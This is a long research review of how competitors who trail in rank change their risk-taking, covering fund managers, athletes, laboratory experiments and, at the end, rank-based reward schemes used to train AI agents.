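Most of the losses came from bets on particular companies or industries. Funds that took more risk by holding less cash or by buying shares that move strongly with the market lost much less. Trading costs don't seem to explain the poor results, because these were concentrated among funds that traded little.

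Funds with higher fees, which gain more from new money, raised their risk more often and did worse afterwards. Among funds with above-average fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and those that did earned 2.9% a year less than predicted. Among cheaper funds, 10.5% raised it that much, and those earned 1.2% a year less than predicted. This suggests that the funds were putting their own income ahead of their investors' returns, although unskilled managers may also change their portfolios more. The comparison includes every fund that added risk, whether or not it was behind, so it does not isolate the cost of trying to catch up.

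The gambles may not even improve a fund's rank much. Swedroe's *Underperformance Can Mean More Risk* describes research on funds that fell behind and then made their portfolios less like their benchmarks. The response was strongest among funds within reach of the winners. Moving away from the benchmark made a fund more likely to rise in the ranking, but on average it did not improve the fund's rank in the last quarter, because it also brought a small chance of a severe fall. L's gamble with a 97% chance of a small gain was lopsided in the same way.

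People who never invested in a trailing fund may also be worse off. Han, Roussanov and Ruan studied American share prices from 1982 to 2018 in *Mutual Fund Risk Shifting and Risk Anomalies*, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises. They argue that trailing funds buy risky shares to catch up and push their prices too high, so those shares then do worse than their risk would justify. Financial economists had long blamed this pattern on small investors who treat shares as lottery tickets.

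Their best evidence comes from a change in how the ratings company Morningstar ranked share funds. Until June 2002, it ranked them all together. It then began to rank each fund against others of the same style. Before the change, the overpriced shares in trailing funds were those that moved most strongly with the market as a whole. Afterwards, they were instead those that moved most strongly with other shares of the same style.

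A new ranking system should have changed which risks managers took if they wanted to beat particular rivals, but not if they simply liked risk or were trying to win back losses. Prices are indirect evidence, though, and other things were also changing in June 2002, in the middle of a long market slump.

### What would reconcile the results

Many of these findings could all be true if managers respond to two performance thresholds, one for winning a prize and one for keeping their jobs. Managers gain from taking more risk when they are just short of a bonus or a top ranking, or when they expect to be fired. They gain from taking less when they are comfortably past the prize threshold, or when they have little hope of a prize but a fairly safe job.

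A test that splits funds at the median would group together midyear losers who are close to a prize, those protecting their jobs and those with nothing left to protect. On average, they could increase risk, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many of each there were that year. A falling market would bring more managers closer to being fired and make the prize less valuable, so the average could change from year to year even if no manager's reasoning did.

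This account gives leading hedge funds no obvious reason to add risk, unless their managers care more about their share of profits than about rank. It also does not explain why the mutual funds furthest behind cut their risk most in Chen and colleagues' data, unless their risk was only returning to normal.

A better test would use frequent records of funds' holdings to separate trades from drift. It would measure risk against the rivals or index used to set the manager's pay, compare funds that had taken the same risk in the first half, and record each fund's distance from both lines. Ideally, it would also include more changes like Morningstar's, in which a fund's rivals change but its own return doesn't.

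Evidence so far indicates that some trailing managers take more risk, especially when a prize is within reach or their investors can leave quickly, but that trailing mutual funds as a group do not reliably do so. In Chen and colleagues' data, fund volatility averages 20%, and the average change in volatility, for leaders and for trailing funds alike, differs from the middle group's by less than half a percentage point.

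## How athletes' risk-taking varies with their position

In some sports, researchers can see the risk an athlete takes before anyone knows the result, whereas they have to estimate a fund's risk from its returns. A weightlifter announces the weight he will attempt, and a golfer either aims at a distant green or plays short of it. The ranking at that moment is also public, so researchers can compare the risks taken by athletes who are just behind, far behind or close to elimination.

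### Just behind and far behind

Weightlifters get three attempts at the snatch, in which they lift the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, in which they pause with the bar at their shoulders. The heaviest successful lift of each kind counts towards the total. Attempting a heavier weight offers a larger gain but is more likely to fail. Lifts fail often enough that the average athlete's best and worst positions during a competition are more than six places apart.

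*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 weightlifters who competed at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. It compares the weights that the same athlete announced at different positions in the same competition.

| Position before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with first place |
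|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk-taking peaked at sixth place and then declined. Below 17th, athletes announced about the same weight as they would have in first.

An athlete's position depends on his earlier attempts, which can bias these comparisons. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, the difference between first and sixth place rose to at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. They estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg would lower it by about two points. The true reduction may be larger, because lifters probably choose heavier weights when they feel strong.

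Among neighbouring positions, risk-taking differed most between first and second and between third and fourth. Only the top three win medals, so a lifter in fourth could win one by moving up a single place and would lose little by slipping to fifth. A lifter in 20th would probably miss the medals even if he lifted a much heavier bar.

Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true.

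Leaders may also choose lighter weights because they expect to lift worse under pressure, even if they aren't trying to protect their lead. An athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute mainly to psychological pressure at the top.

In match-play golf, two players compete to win individual holes. Losing a hole by five strokes counts the same as losing it by one, so a player can gamble on one hole without damaging the rest of his match. *Risk taking in competition* (Ozbeklik and Smith, 2017) examined 579 professional matches and more than 18,000 holes from 2003 to 2013. *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination* (Adams and Waddell, 2017) reports that players took more risk when they were doing worse than their opponent, as did players with a lower world ranking. However, Ozbeklik and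 Smith measured risk by how much scores varied, and a golfer who is playing badly may have erratic scores and fall behind without deciding to gamble.

### Whether the gamble helps

Basketball has a convenient measure of risk because long-range shots are worth three points and other shots from open play are worth two. A two-point shot that goes in half the time and a three-point shot that goes in a third of the time both average one point, but the variance is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Goldman and Rao argue in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three* that a team should simply maximise its average points when plenty of time remains. As time runs out, a trailing team should value variance more and a leading team should value it less.

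Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, studied the 2007–08 NBA season. They measured risk by the share of shots that were three-point attempts. Trailing teams attempted more three-pointers, but this was inefficient in the vast majority of cases. It improved a team's chance of winning only when the team was far behind.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each team has 20 possessions left and normally takes two-point shots that go in half the time. The trailing team can switch entirely to three-point shots, but only 30% of them will go in. The switch costs it two points on average and makes the final margin more variable. With a bell curve as an approximation, its chances of winning are:

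| Points behind | Keeps taking two-point shots | Switches to three-point shots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Switching to riskier play hurts a basketball team that is three points behind, makes no difference at ten and helps at twenty, when the game is nearly lost anyway. Teams that are slightly behind can therefore take risks too soon, whereas hockey coaches waited too long to pull the goalie.

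More recent data also suggest that three-point attempts yield fewer points late in close games. *HoopMind* (2026), a paper on a system for planning basketball plays, uses play-by-play records from 21 seasons. In 2023–24, players made 36.9% of their three-point shots overall but only 31.7% in the last five minutes of games with a margin of five points or less, a difference of about 0.16 points per attempt. Tighter defence, worse shot selection or nerves could explain the drop.

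Three-point shots also rose from 18.7% of all shots to 39.5% over those seasons. A team that takes many of them today may just be playing normally, so the 2007–08 results may not apply to the current game. But Jane (2024), in *Interim performance information and risk taking in a tournament*, found that being ahead or behind affected whether NBA players took risky shots. The size of the effect depended on the score and the time left, and differed between the Covid period and other times.

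### Pressure from behind

A weightlifter who attempts too much mostly harms his own chances. A racing driver who takes a risk can crash into other people.

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes in the top series of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals were close behind them in the rankings, and this had a stronger effect than having rivals close ahead. The effect was greatest when the rankings changed little from race to race, so drivers could tell who threatened their position.

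In the model by Chen and colleagues, a leader with only a small lead over several rivals should gamble, because at least one of the rivals will probably do well. A driver just ahead of several others may be in a similar position, which could explain the apparent conflict with the idea that leaders avoid risk to protect their lead.

However, crashes are an imperfect measure of a driver's choices. Drivers with similar rankings may be similarly fast and so spend more time close together on the track. This should make rivals ahead as dangerous as rivals behind, so it doesn't easily explain why rivals behind mattered more. Alternatively, the pursuer may take the risk and hit the car in front, and the crash would then count against the driver defending his place.

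Lifters reacted differently from drivers to pressure from behind. They chose lighter weights when the rival below was close and the rival above was out of reach. A driver can try to block a rival from passing, which is dangerous, but a lifter can't stop a rival from lifting.

Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found more accidents in the end-of-season playoff races than in other races. In the races leading up to the playoffs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points did, which suggests that rank itself mattered. Drivers outside the top ten could no longer win the title but still raced during the playoffs, so risks taken by title contenders could endanger them too.

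### The threat of elimination

Most tournaments on the PGA Tour, the main American professional golf circuit, last four days, with a cut after the second. Between 2002 and 2016, usually only the top 70 players and anyone tied for 70th continued. The rest won no money. In a tournament with the median purse of $6 million, the last-place finisher among those who made the cut won $12,000.

Adams and Waddell studied 526 tournaments played under this rule in those years. For each hole, they calculated how many strokes the player was inside or outside the cut at the time. They measured risk on holes where the tour records whether a golfer tries to reach the green a shot early, which can save a stroke but often leaves the ball in a hazard if the shot misses. Golfers tried this on about half of 445,000 opportunities and succeeded on about a quarter of those attempts.

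A golfer gambled 2.7 percentage points more often when he was outside the cut than when he was inside it in the same tournament. The first two days include about seven holes where a golfer could gamble, so even one who stayed outside the cut throughout would gamble only about one extra time every five tournaments.

Players outside the cut also played better. Their gambles succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often, and they took 0.05 fewer strokes per hole. More than half of that improvement came from putting, where players can take few risks, so the threat of elimination seems to have improved concentration as well. Adams and Waddell attribute 23% of the improvement on the risky holes to successful extra gambles, with an upper bound of 49%.

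The players who took more risks outside the cut were mainly the weaker ones. Golfers without a world ranking gambled 2.9 percentage points more often when they were outside the cut, but for the top 100 the difference was 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Top players usually have a good chance of getting back inside the cut without changing how they play.

Risk-taking also rose by about 1.4 points for each further stroke outside the cut. Adams and Waddell fitted a straight line on each side of the cut, so their model could not have shown whether risk-taking fell among golfers who were hopelessly behind, as it did among weightlifters far down the ranking.

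The 2.7-point difference may have arisen because golfers outside the cut took more risk, or because those inside it took less to protect their place. The threat of missing the cut can have both effects, much as the fear of dismissal can make one fund manager cautious and another reckless.

The evidence from team sports is mixed. Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner compared men's and women's professional basketball in North America (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking*, 2016). Men's teams took more risk near the end of games when a successful gamble could secure a win, while women's teams took less. But men's teams did not increase their risk when failure would mean losing the tournament.

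That exception is hard to explain by incentives alone, because a team that wants to win should choose whatever gives it the best chance, whether or not a defeat would end its season. Fear of blame or an aversion to sudden death could make the players more cautious, and the same might be true of hockey coaches. Opponents in elimination games may also be better at stopping risky plays.

In volleyball, the threat of elimination seems to have had the opposite effect. *Risk-Taking in High-Stakes Competition* (Dagaev, Ibragimova and Lodneva, 2026) examined the type of serve and the placement of attacks in 8,670 rallies from 52 matches at the 2024 Olympics. Both men and women took more risk in the knockout stage. Late in sets, both attacked more cautiously, but men attempted riskier serves.

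*Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* uses a natural experiment with professional teams and finds no sign that teams behind after the first stage took more risk in the second. Adams and Waddell, discussing an earlier version of the paper, which covered pairs of soccer matches, suggest that looking at a team as a whole may hide how individuals respond.

### Ability, opponents and record-keeping

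Weaker athletes are behind more often, and they may take more risks whatever the score. Comparing trailing athletes with leaders would then show a link between rank and risk even if nobody responded to rank.

The weightlifting study and the golf study of the cut account for differences between athletes by comparing each athlete's behavior at different points in a single competition. In golf, this adjustment made little difference to the estimated increase in risk-taking, which Adams and Waddell put at 2.3 points before it and 2.7 after. It had a much larger effect on the estimated improvement in scores, which rose from about 0.01 strokes per hole to 0.05.

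McFall and Rotthoff (2020), in *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*, looked at second shots on par-five holes, which good players normally finish in five strokes. Golfers often have to choose between playing these shots boldly and playing them safe. An earlier version of the paper counted a golfer as taking a risk if his ball was near the green a shot early. Adams and Waddell object that this may partly measure ability, since a golfer who hits the ball a long way will often get there early whatever his position in the tournament. The earlier version also found that golfers took more risk when their current position was further from their world ranking, so they may have been comparing themselves with their own expectations as well as with their rivals.

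Comparing athletes with themselves creates a different problem. Suppose a golfer averages 4.0 strokes a hole over two days but 4.2 on the first. His average on the second must be 3.8, so he will appear to have improved after falling behind even if he never reacted to his position. Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this using information from earlier attempts, which roughly halved the estimated effect of rank on successful lifts. Adams and Waddell did not correct for it, but they looked for a sudden change at the cut, and this bias should mostly produce a gradual change.

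An athlete may also be behind because he took risks. A lifter who attempts too much and fails drops down the ranking, and the rules don't let him choose a lighter weight for his next attempt at the same lift. Low-ranked lifters would then tend to attempt heavy weights even if their rank didn't affect their choices. Genakos and Pagliero therefore controlled for the previous weight and whether the athlete had lifted it.

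Team sports add another complication because opponents also respond to the score. A basketball team protecting a lead may guard against three-point shots and leave easier two-point shots open. The number of three-point attempts would then understate how much risk the trailing team wanted to take. Weightlifters and golfers face no defenders, so their choices are easier to interpret.

Basketball play-by-play data is detailed, but the score next to each shot includes the points from that shot. When *HoopMind* used those scores, teams at least 16 points ahead appeared to make 55.4% of their shots, compared with 40.3% for teams at least 16 behind. Subtracting each shot's own points brought the figure to between 46.9% and 48.6% whatever the score. The same mistake could badly distort a study of whether risky shots help trailing teams.

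Teams do not always gamble when behind. In professional matches of *League of Legends*, a five-a-side computer game, teams compete for powerful monsters that appear at known places and give a bonus to whoever kills them. *Allocation Before the Clock* (2026) tracks where players go when these monsters appear. Forty-five seconds after a monster called the baron first appeared, trailing teams had left the area empty 34.8 percentage points more often than leading teams. Of 300 comparisons across monsters and times, 53 were statistically robust, and in all 53 trailing teams stayed away more.

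A team that is absent from an area isn't necessarily being cautious, since its players may be attacking somewhere else. Teams that are ahead also tend to have stronger characters, so a trailing team that turns up would probably lose the fight. Falling behind in this game therefore worsens the odds of a team's gambles, whereas a golfer faces the same shot whether he is inside or outside the cut.

### Where the sports agree and differ

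The findings from weightlifting and golf agree most clearly, and these sports also have the best measures of risk. Weightlifters just short of a medal and golfers just outside the cut take more risk than they do when they have secured a medal or a place inside the cut. This supports the premise that real competitors respond to rank, though the changes are small. Weightlifters add a kilogram or two to the bar, and golfers take about three extra gambles in every hundred opportunities. Basketball teams also take more risk when they are behind, but their opponents' tactics make the cause less certain.

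The sports differ most when competitors are far behind. Lifters return to safer choices, golfers seem to keep taking more risk, and basketball teams benefit from extra three-point shots only when the deficit is large. Some of this difference may depend on how likely a gamble is to bring the prize within reach. One heavier lift rarely moves someone from 20th place to a medal, but a golfer several strokes outside the cut may still have many holes left to make them up.

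Findings on the threat of elimination also differ by sport. It is associated with more risk-taking in golf and Olympic volleyball, but seems to remove the usual increase in men's basketball. In racing, competitors may take dangerous risks to keep a position as well as to gain one.

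## Laboratory experiments on prizes, rank and falling behind

Researchers who study sport struggle to separate the effect of an athlete's standing from the effect of ability. In a laboratory, experimenters can give everyone the same gambles and let chance decide who falls behind. They can also add or remove a prize, which a league or fund company is unlikely to do for a study.

### Contests for a prize

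Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied a contest in which two players simultaneously choose between a safe option and a risky one, and one of them may already have a lead. In theory, the leader's best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risks are correlated. The players mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014), in *Rank matters*, report that leaders were more likely to choose the safe option when the risks were independent, but might copy the laggard's risky choice when the risks were correlated, which suggests that people sometimes take risks to protect a lead.

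Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, ran a longer contest with 120 students in Norway, who competed in groups of three over nine rounds. In each round, every player received 100 units and chose how much to stake on a lottery. Two times in three, the player lost the stake. Otherwise she kept it and won 2.5 times as much on top. Whoever had the most units after nine rounds won 600 kroner, about $108 at the time, and the other two got only a small fee for taking part. Another 160 students faced the same lottery without rivals and kept whatever they earned.

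Half of the students saw the results and chose a new stake after every round. The others did so only every three rounds. The table gives the average stake out of 100.

| | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students keep their own earnings | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| One prize for three players | 59.9 | 54.7 |

A prize alone was not enough to make people take more risk. Competing for it raised stakes by about 11 units when players could follow the contest round by round, but not when they had to commit for three rounds at a time.

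Among players who saw results every round, trailing players staked 68.2 units on average and leaders staked 47.2. Among players who saw results every three rounds, trailing players staked more than leaders only in the last three rounds (77.2 against 54.8). Leaders staked more in the middle three rounds, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The simplest of these comparisons treat each player's repeated decisions as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But Eriksen and Kvaløy also fitted a model that allows for differences between players, their previous stakes and the limits of 0 and 100 on each stake. In that model, the gap in stakes between leaders and followers remained large among players who saw results every round. Being behind at all mattered much more than how far behind a player was, since an extra 100 units of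 deficit raised the stake by only about 3.5 units.

Leaders had good reason to keep staking something. Suppose one round remains and both followers are *a* units behind and stake everything. A leader who stakes nothing wins if both followers lose their lotteries, which happens 4/9 of the time, or 44%. If she stakes more than 100 − 0.4*a*, she also wins whenever her own lottery pays out, and her chance rises to

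1/3 + 2/3 × 4/9 = 63%.

A leader needs to stake just over 80 units with a lead of 50, and just over 20 with a lead of 200. She can stop gambling only if her lead is more than 250. Leaders who stake about half their money may therefore still be protecting their lead.

Two features of this experiment limit what we can infer from it about L, the fund manager who gave up expected return to catch up. The lottery returned an average profit of one-sixth of the stake, so trailing players who staked more also raised their expected total. Players who were behind had also usually just lost some lotteries, so they may have staked more partly to win back their losses.

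In the draft, Eriksen and Kvaløy also reported that competition reverses a well-known pattern, in which people take less risk when they check their results more often, because they notice more losses. In the published paper (2014), they claimed only that the pattern disappears in tournaments, with a tendency to reverse.

### Too much risk for the prize

In Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), *No guts, no glory*, the best strategy in the tournament was to take no risk. Fewer than 10% of players followed it in the first rounds of the most competitive version. Most players who chose inferior strategies took even more risk as the game went on.

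The contest did not reward gambling, so these players were not taking risks as a correct response to incentives. This makes it harder to explain risk-taking in contests purely by incentives. The players may have assumed that winning takes boldness, or copied winners who had been lucky. The second explanation has some support, since players took significantly less risk when the researchers stopped showing them the winner's decisions each round. They also took less risk when they had fewer rivals.

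In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found that people took more risk when a smaller share of contestants could win, as theory predicts for contests with a fixed share of winners.

People respond to changes in their rank as well as to the rank itself. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), participants made their portfolios riskier when they learned that their rank was low, in every trading period and whatever the return on the safe investment. They also added risk after losing places and cut it after gaining them, regardless of where they stood, so even a leader who had just slipped a little would tend to take more risk. Comparing leaders with followers at a single moment mixes the effect of rank with the effect of recent changes in rank.

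### Rank without a prize

If people who are behind take risks only to win a prize, they should stop when there is no prize. Dijk and colleagues tested this in 18 sessions of ten people each. In one version, participants earned money in proportion to their own results and saw nobody else's. In another, they were paid the same way but could see how they compared with others. In the third, pay depended entirely on rank, with the steepest rewards at the top.

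In each of twelve periods, participants divided 100 shares among lotteries with an average return of zero. One type lost 15 tokens a share five times in six and gained 75 otherwise. Another gained 15 tokens a share five times in six and lost 75 otherwise. These two types have the same variance and differ only in skewness, which measures how lopsided the possible results are. Skewness is positive for the first type, a long shot, and negative for the second, which offers a likely small gain and a rare large loss.

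People who were behind preferred long shots, while those ahead preferred likely small gains. Measuring only variance could have missed this difference. The pattern was almost identical whether or not rank affected pay, but it did not appear when people had no information about others.

That last result helps distinguish loss-chasing from a response to being behind others. Participants who saw only their own tokens could still lose money and want it back, but the pattern appeared only when participants knew that others were doing better.

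However, every lottery returned zero on average, so nobody had to give up expected earnings to pursue a higher rank. People might let an unpaid ranking decide between two such lotteries but still refuse one that loses money on average.

A short calculation shows why skewness matters. Suppose a competitor can choose any gamble with two outcomes, an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. She is W above the average of her rivals, or below it if W is negative. Dijk and colleagues' model pays her nothing for finishing below average and pays in proportion to her margin for finishing above it. Her best gamble then has a skewness of

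−2W/*s*.

If a competitor is one standard deviation behind, her best choice is a 15% chance of gaining 2.4 standard deviations and an 85% chance of losing 0.4. If she is one standard deviation ahead, her best choice is an 85% chance of gaining 0.4 and a 15% chance of losing 2.4.

With a fixed prize for finishing ahead, the answer changes for a competitor who is only narrowly behind. Someone half a standard deviation behind should take an 80% chance of gaining just over half a standard deviation, although the other 20% brings a loss of about two. Her chance of winning is

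1/(1 + *d*²/*s*²),

where *d* is her deficit. She should choose a long shot only if she is more than one standard deviation behind. The preference for long shots in the experiment therefore may not carry over to close contests with a single prize.

### Finance professionals and students

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. They showed some participants a ranking that had no effect on pay and gave others a prize that depended on rank. Both the ranking and the prize led professionals who were behind to take more risk, but only the prize affected the students.

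A 2016 draft by Kirchler and colleagues covered the first 204 professionals. They found that those who were behind took the highest risks, and that adding money to the ranking did not increase risk-taking further. They attributed the effect to a desire for a positive self-image. *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions* notes that the rankings were anonymous and private, so the professionals could not have been trying to impress anyone else.

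*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) tested 864 students and 330 professionals to see what happens when an experimenter publicly announces the winners or losers. The announcement made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk for private reasons.

Professionals care more than students about a ranking that pays nothing, perhaps because finance attracts people who dislike being beaten or because years of league tables teach them to dislike it. These experiments cannot show which explanation is right, since researchers cannot assign people to careers at random.

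An unpaid ranking had no effect on the students, yet one did affect the participants in Dijk and colleagues' experiment. The two teams measured different things, and a ranking might change which lopsided gamble people prefer without changing how much risk they take overall. Or the effect may be weaker outside finance and so show up in only some experiments.

The results for professionals are harder to reconcile with the evidence from mutual funds. If rank alone makes professionals gamble, fund managers should do so however they are paid, since nearly all of them can look up their ranking. But Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan found no risk shifting around the benchmark in funds without performance pay. Managers have far more at stake than participants in an experiment, including their jobs and other people's savings, which may easily matter more to them than a low rank.

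People may react more to the size of the gap between themselves and others than to their rank. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) gave participants unequal amounts of money and separated the effect of the amounts from the effect of an explicit ranking. The unequal amounts affected risk-taking, while the ranking mattered less. If the leader has $100, someone in second place with $99 may feel very differently from someone in second place with $10. In most contests, rank and the gap change together, so their effects are easy to confuse.

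### A race between Safe and Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han set up their experiment as a technology race between two companies, each run by one participant. Researchers have since had language models play the same race.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earns 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player therefore earns 1.4 units more in that round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does.

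The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. Whoever has taken the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or tied player then faces a setback, with probability

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback wiped out everything the player earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk, even after choosing Unsafe every time.

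Under this last rule, Unsafe can cost a player money only if she ends up winning or tying, whereas L's gamble cost her employer's investors money when it failed. A player who is sure to lose should always choose Unsafe, because it pays an extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race at the 60% maximum, one more Unsafe choice raises the chance of losing the prize by 6.7 percentage points. So trailing players might choose Unsafe more often even if they had no hope of catching up.

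Catching up may not be worthwhile either. The table shows what a player earns on average when her rival always chooses Unsafe. She can choose Unsafe every time and tie, or choose Safe once and stay half a step behind.

| Maximum risk | Matches the rival and ties | Stays half a step behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| 60% | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 16.6 |

At 90%, losing narrowly pays more than twice as much as tying. A player who understood this would be glad to be behind.

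### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Before collecting data, they registered their predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

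The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and test statistics agree with each other. Players therefore responded to risk, but apparently not to the difference between a high risk and a very high one.

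The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The rival's last move mattered most. In their fullest logistic regression, the log odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by an estimated 0.607 if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

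The effect of position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Each row below sums the relevant coefficients from the same model. The last column applies that sum to a player who would choose Unsafe half the time in a level race.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
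| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

After both players chose Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were not, but after their own Unsafe move they chose it less often. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the second pattern applies to a large part of the race.

The estimate of −0.296 is also sensitive to the choice of model. It comes from a model that includes each player's first choice, and its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). The preregistered model gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). In a simpler version that assumes position has the same effect after every history, the coefficient is slightly positive, at 0.106 without the first choice and 0.065 with it, and neither is statistically significant.

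The estimates support only the claim that, right after a round of mutual Safe play, players may have been more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. The paper's title makes the much broader claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

Falling behind could still push players towards Unsafe without the effect showing in these data. Players get ahead in this race only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so people who like Unsafe tend to be in front. This would make leaders look reckless even if falling behind did increase risk-taking. Including the first choice removes some of this bias but probably not all of it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the past moves in their regression depend on the whole earlier race, and that the coefficients do not show cause and effect.

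They also built a model of a population in which players imitate successful strategies. Two of its four strategies always make the same choice, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe at each level of risk, even though none of the strategies depends on who is ahead. This fit therefore supports the finding that players respond to their rival's behaviour, but it gives no independent support to the claim about falling behind.

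A cleaner test would give one randomly chosen player a head start. It would also include a group with no prize for winning, since every pair in this experiment competed for the same 100 units and Unsafe paid more in each round anyway. It would apply the setback to losers as well as winners, so that a player too far behind to win could no longer choose Unsafe without risk.

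## Where AI agents are rewarded for rank

Most of the competitors so far have been people. Their behaviour is relevant to AI agents only if somebody rewards those agents in a similar way, and entering them in a contest is not enough to do that. Four questions show how closely a system resembles L's situation:

1. Does the reward depend on finishing order, or on how good the result is?
2. Is the reward concentrated at the top, so that a middling finish earns little more than last place?
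3. Can the agent see or infer its standing while it can still change what it does?
4. Can it choose how much risk to take?

When most of the reward goes to the top ranks, taking risks can raise an agent's expected reward from the start, even if the agent doesn't know where it stands. If each step up in rank adds the same reward, more variable results help only an agent that is likely to finish in the lower half, and the agent has to know this to act on it.

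| | Depends on order | Concentrated at the top | Standing visible in time | Choice of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by tournament | Yes | Mostly no | No, but the agent may infer it | Some |
| Training on search rankings | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Keeping only the best variant | Yes | Yes | No | Variants differ in risk |
| Leaderboard, for the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaderboard, for the model | Only through the developer | – | Usually no | Some |
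| Trading contest that shows ranks | By instruction | By instruction | Yes | Yes |

### Training by comparison

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A program can check the answer to a maths problem but not the quality of a travel plan, so developers often use a second language model as a judge to score such work. Zhang and colleagues found that this works badly once the agent is fairly good. The scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge's random errors become about as large as the differences between attempts. Their method, ArenaRL, has the judge compare attempts in pairs instead.

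The researchers compared tournament formats using eight attempts at each task. In one, the reference attempt, the model always picks the most likely next word, while the other seven include some randomness. The judge seeds the attempts by comparing each of the seven with the reference, then runs a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom seed. This takes 14 comparisons, against 28 for comparing every pair, and trained agents almost as well. Developers have a practical reason to reward rank, because in the main experiment the travel plans of an agent trained on rank beat a set of baseline plans 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for an agent trained by GRPO, a standard method that uses scores.

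*ArenaFlow*, a later method from much the same team, starts from the same reward. If there are N attempts and the best has rank 0, each attempt earns

r = 1 − rank/(N − 1).

An attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts it beats. With eight attempts, first place earns 1, second place earns 6/7, and so on down to 0 for last place, so moving up one place always adds 1/7.

If an attempt is as good as the others on average, and everyone's results are spread symmetrically around that average, it has an even chance of beating any one of them. Widening its spread doesn't change this, so its expected reward stays at 0.5. But an attempt that is expected to lose most of its comparisons gains from a wider spread, which brings its chance of winning each one closer to a half.

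Rewarding only first place works very differently. In the table, the other seven attempts have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Average quality of the attempt | Expected reward by rank, σ = 1 | Same, σ = 3 | Chance of first place, σ = 1 | Same, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 2% | 22% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13% | 33% |
| +1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 39% | 45% |

If only first place were rewarded, extra spread would help in every row, even for an attempt that is better than the others on average. Under the linear reward, extra spread helps only the weak attempt and hurts the strong one.

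The knockout format could have favored risky attempts. Four of the eight attempts go out in the first round, and if they all got the same reward, a disastrous attempt would earn as much as one that narrowly lost. An attempt whose quality varied enormously would come first half the time and go out in the first round the other half, for an average reward of 0.61. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the judge's scores to rank attempts that go out in the same round. A disastrous attempt then finishes last, which brings the average back to 0.5.

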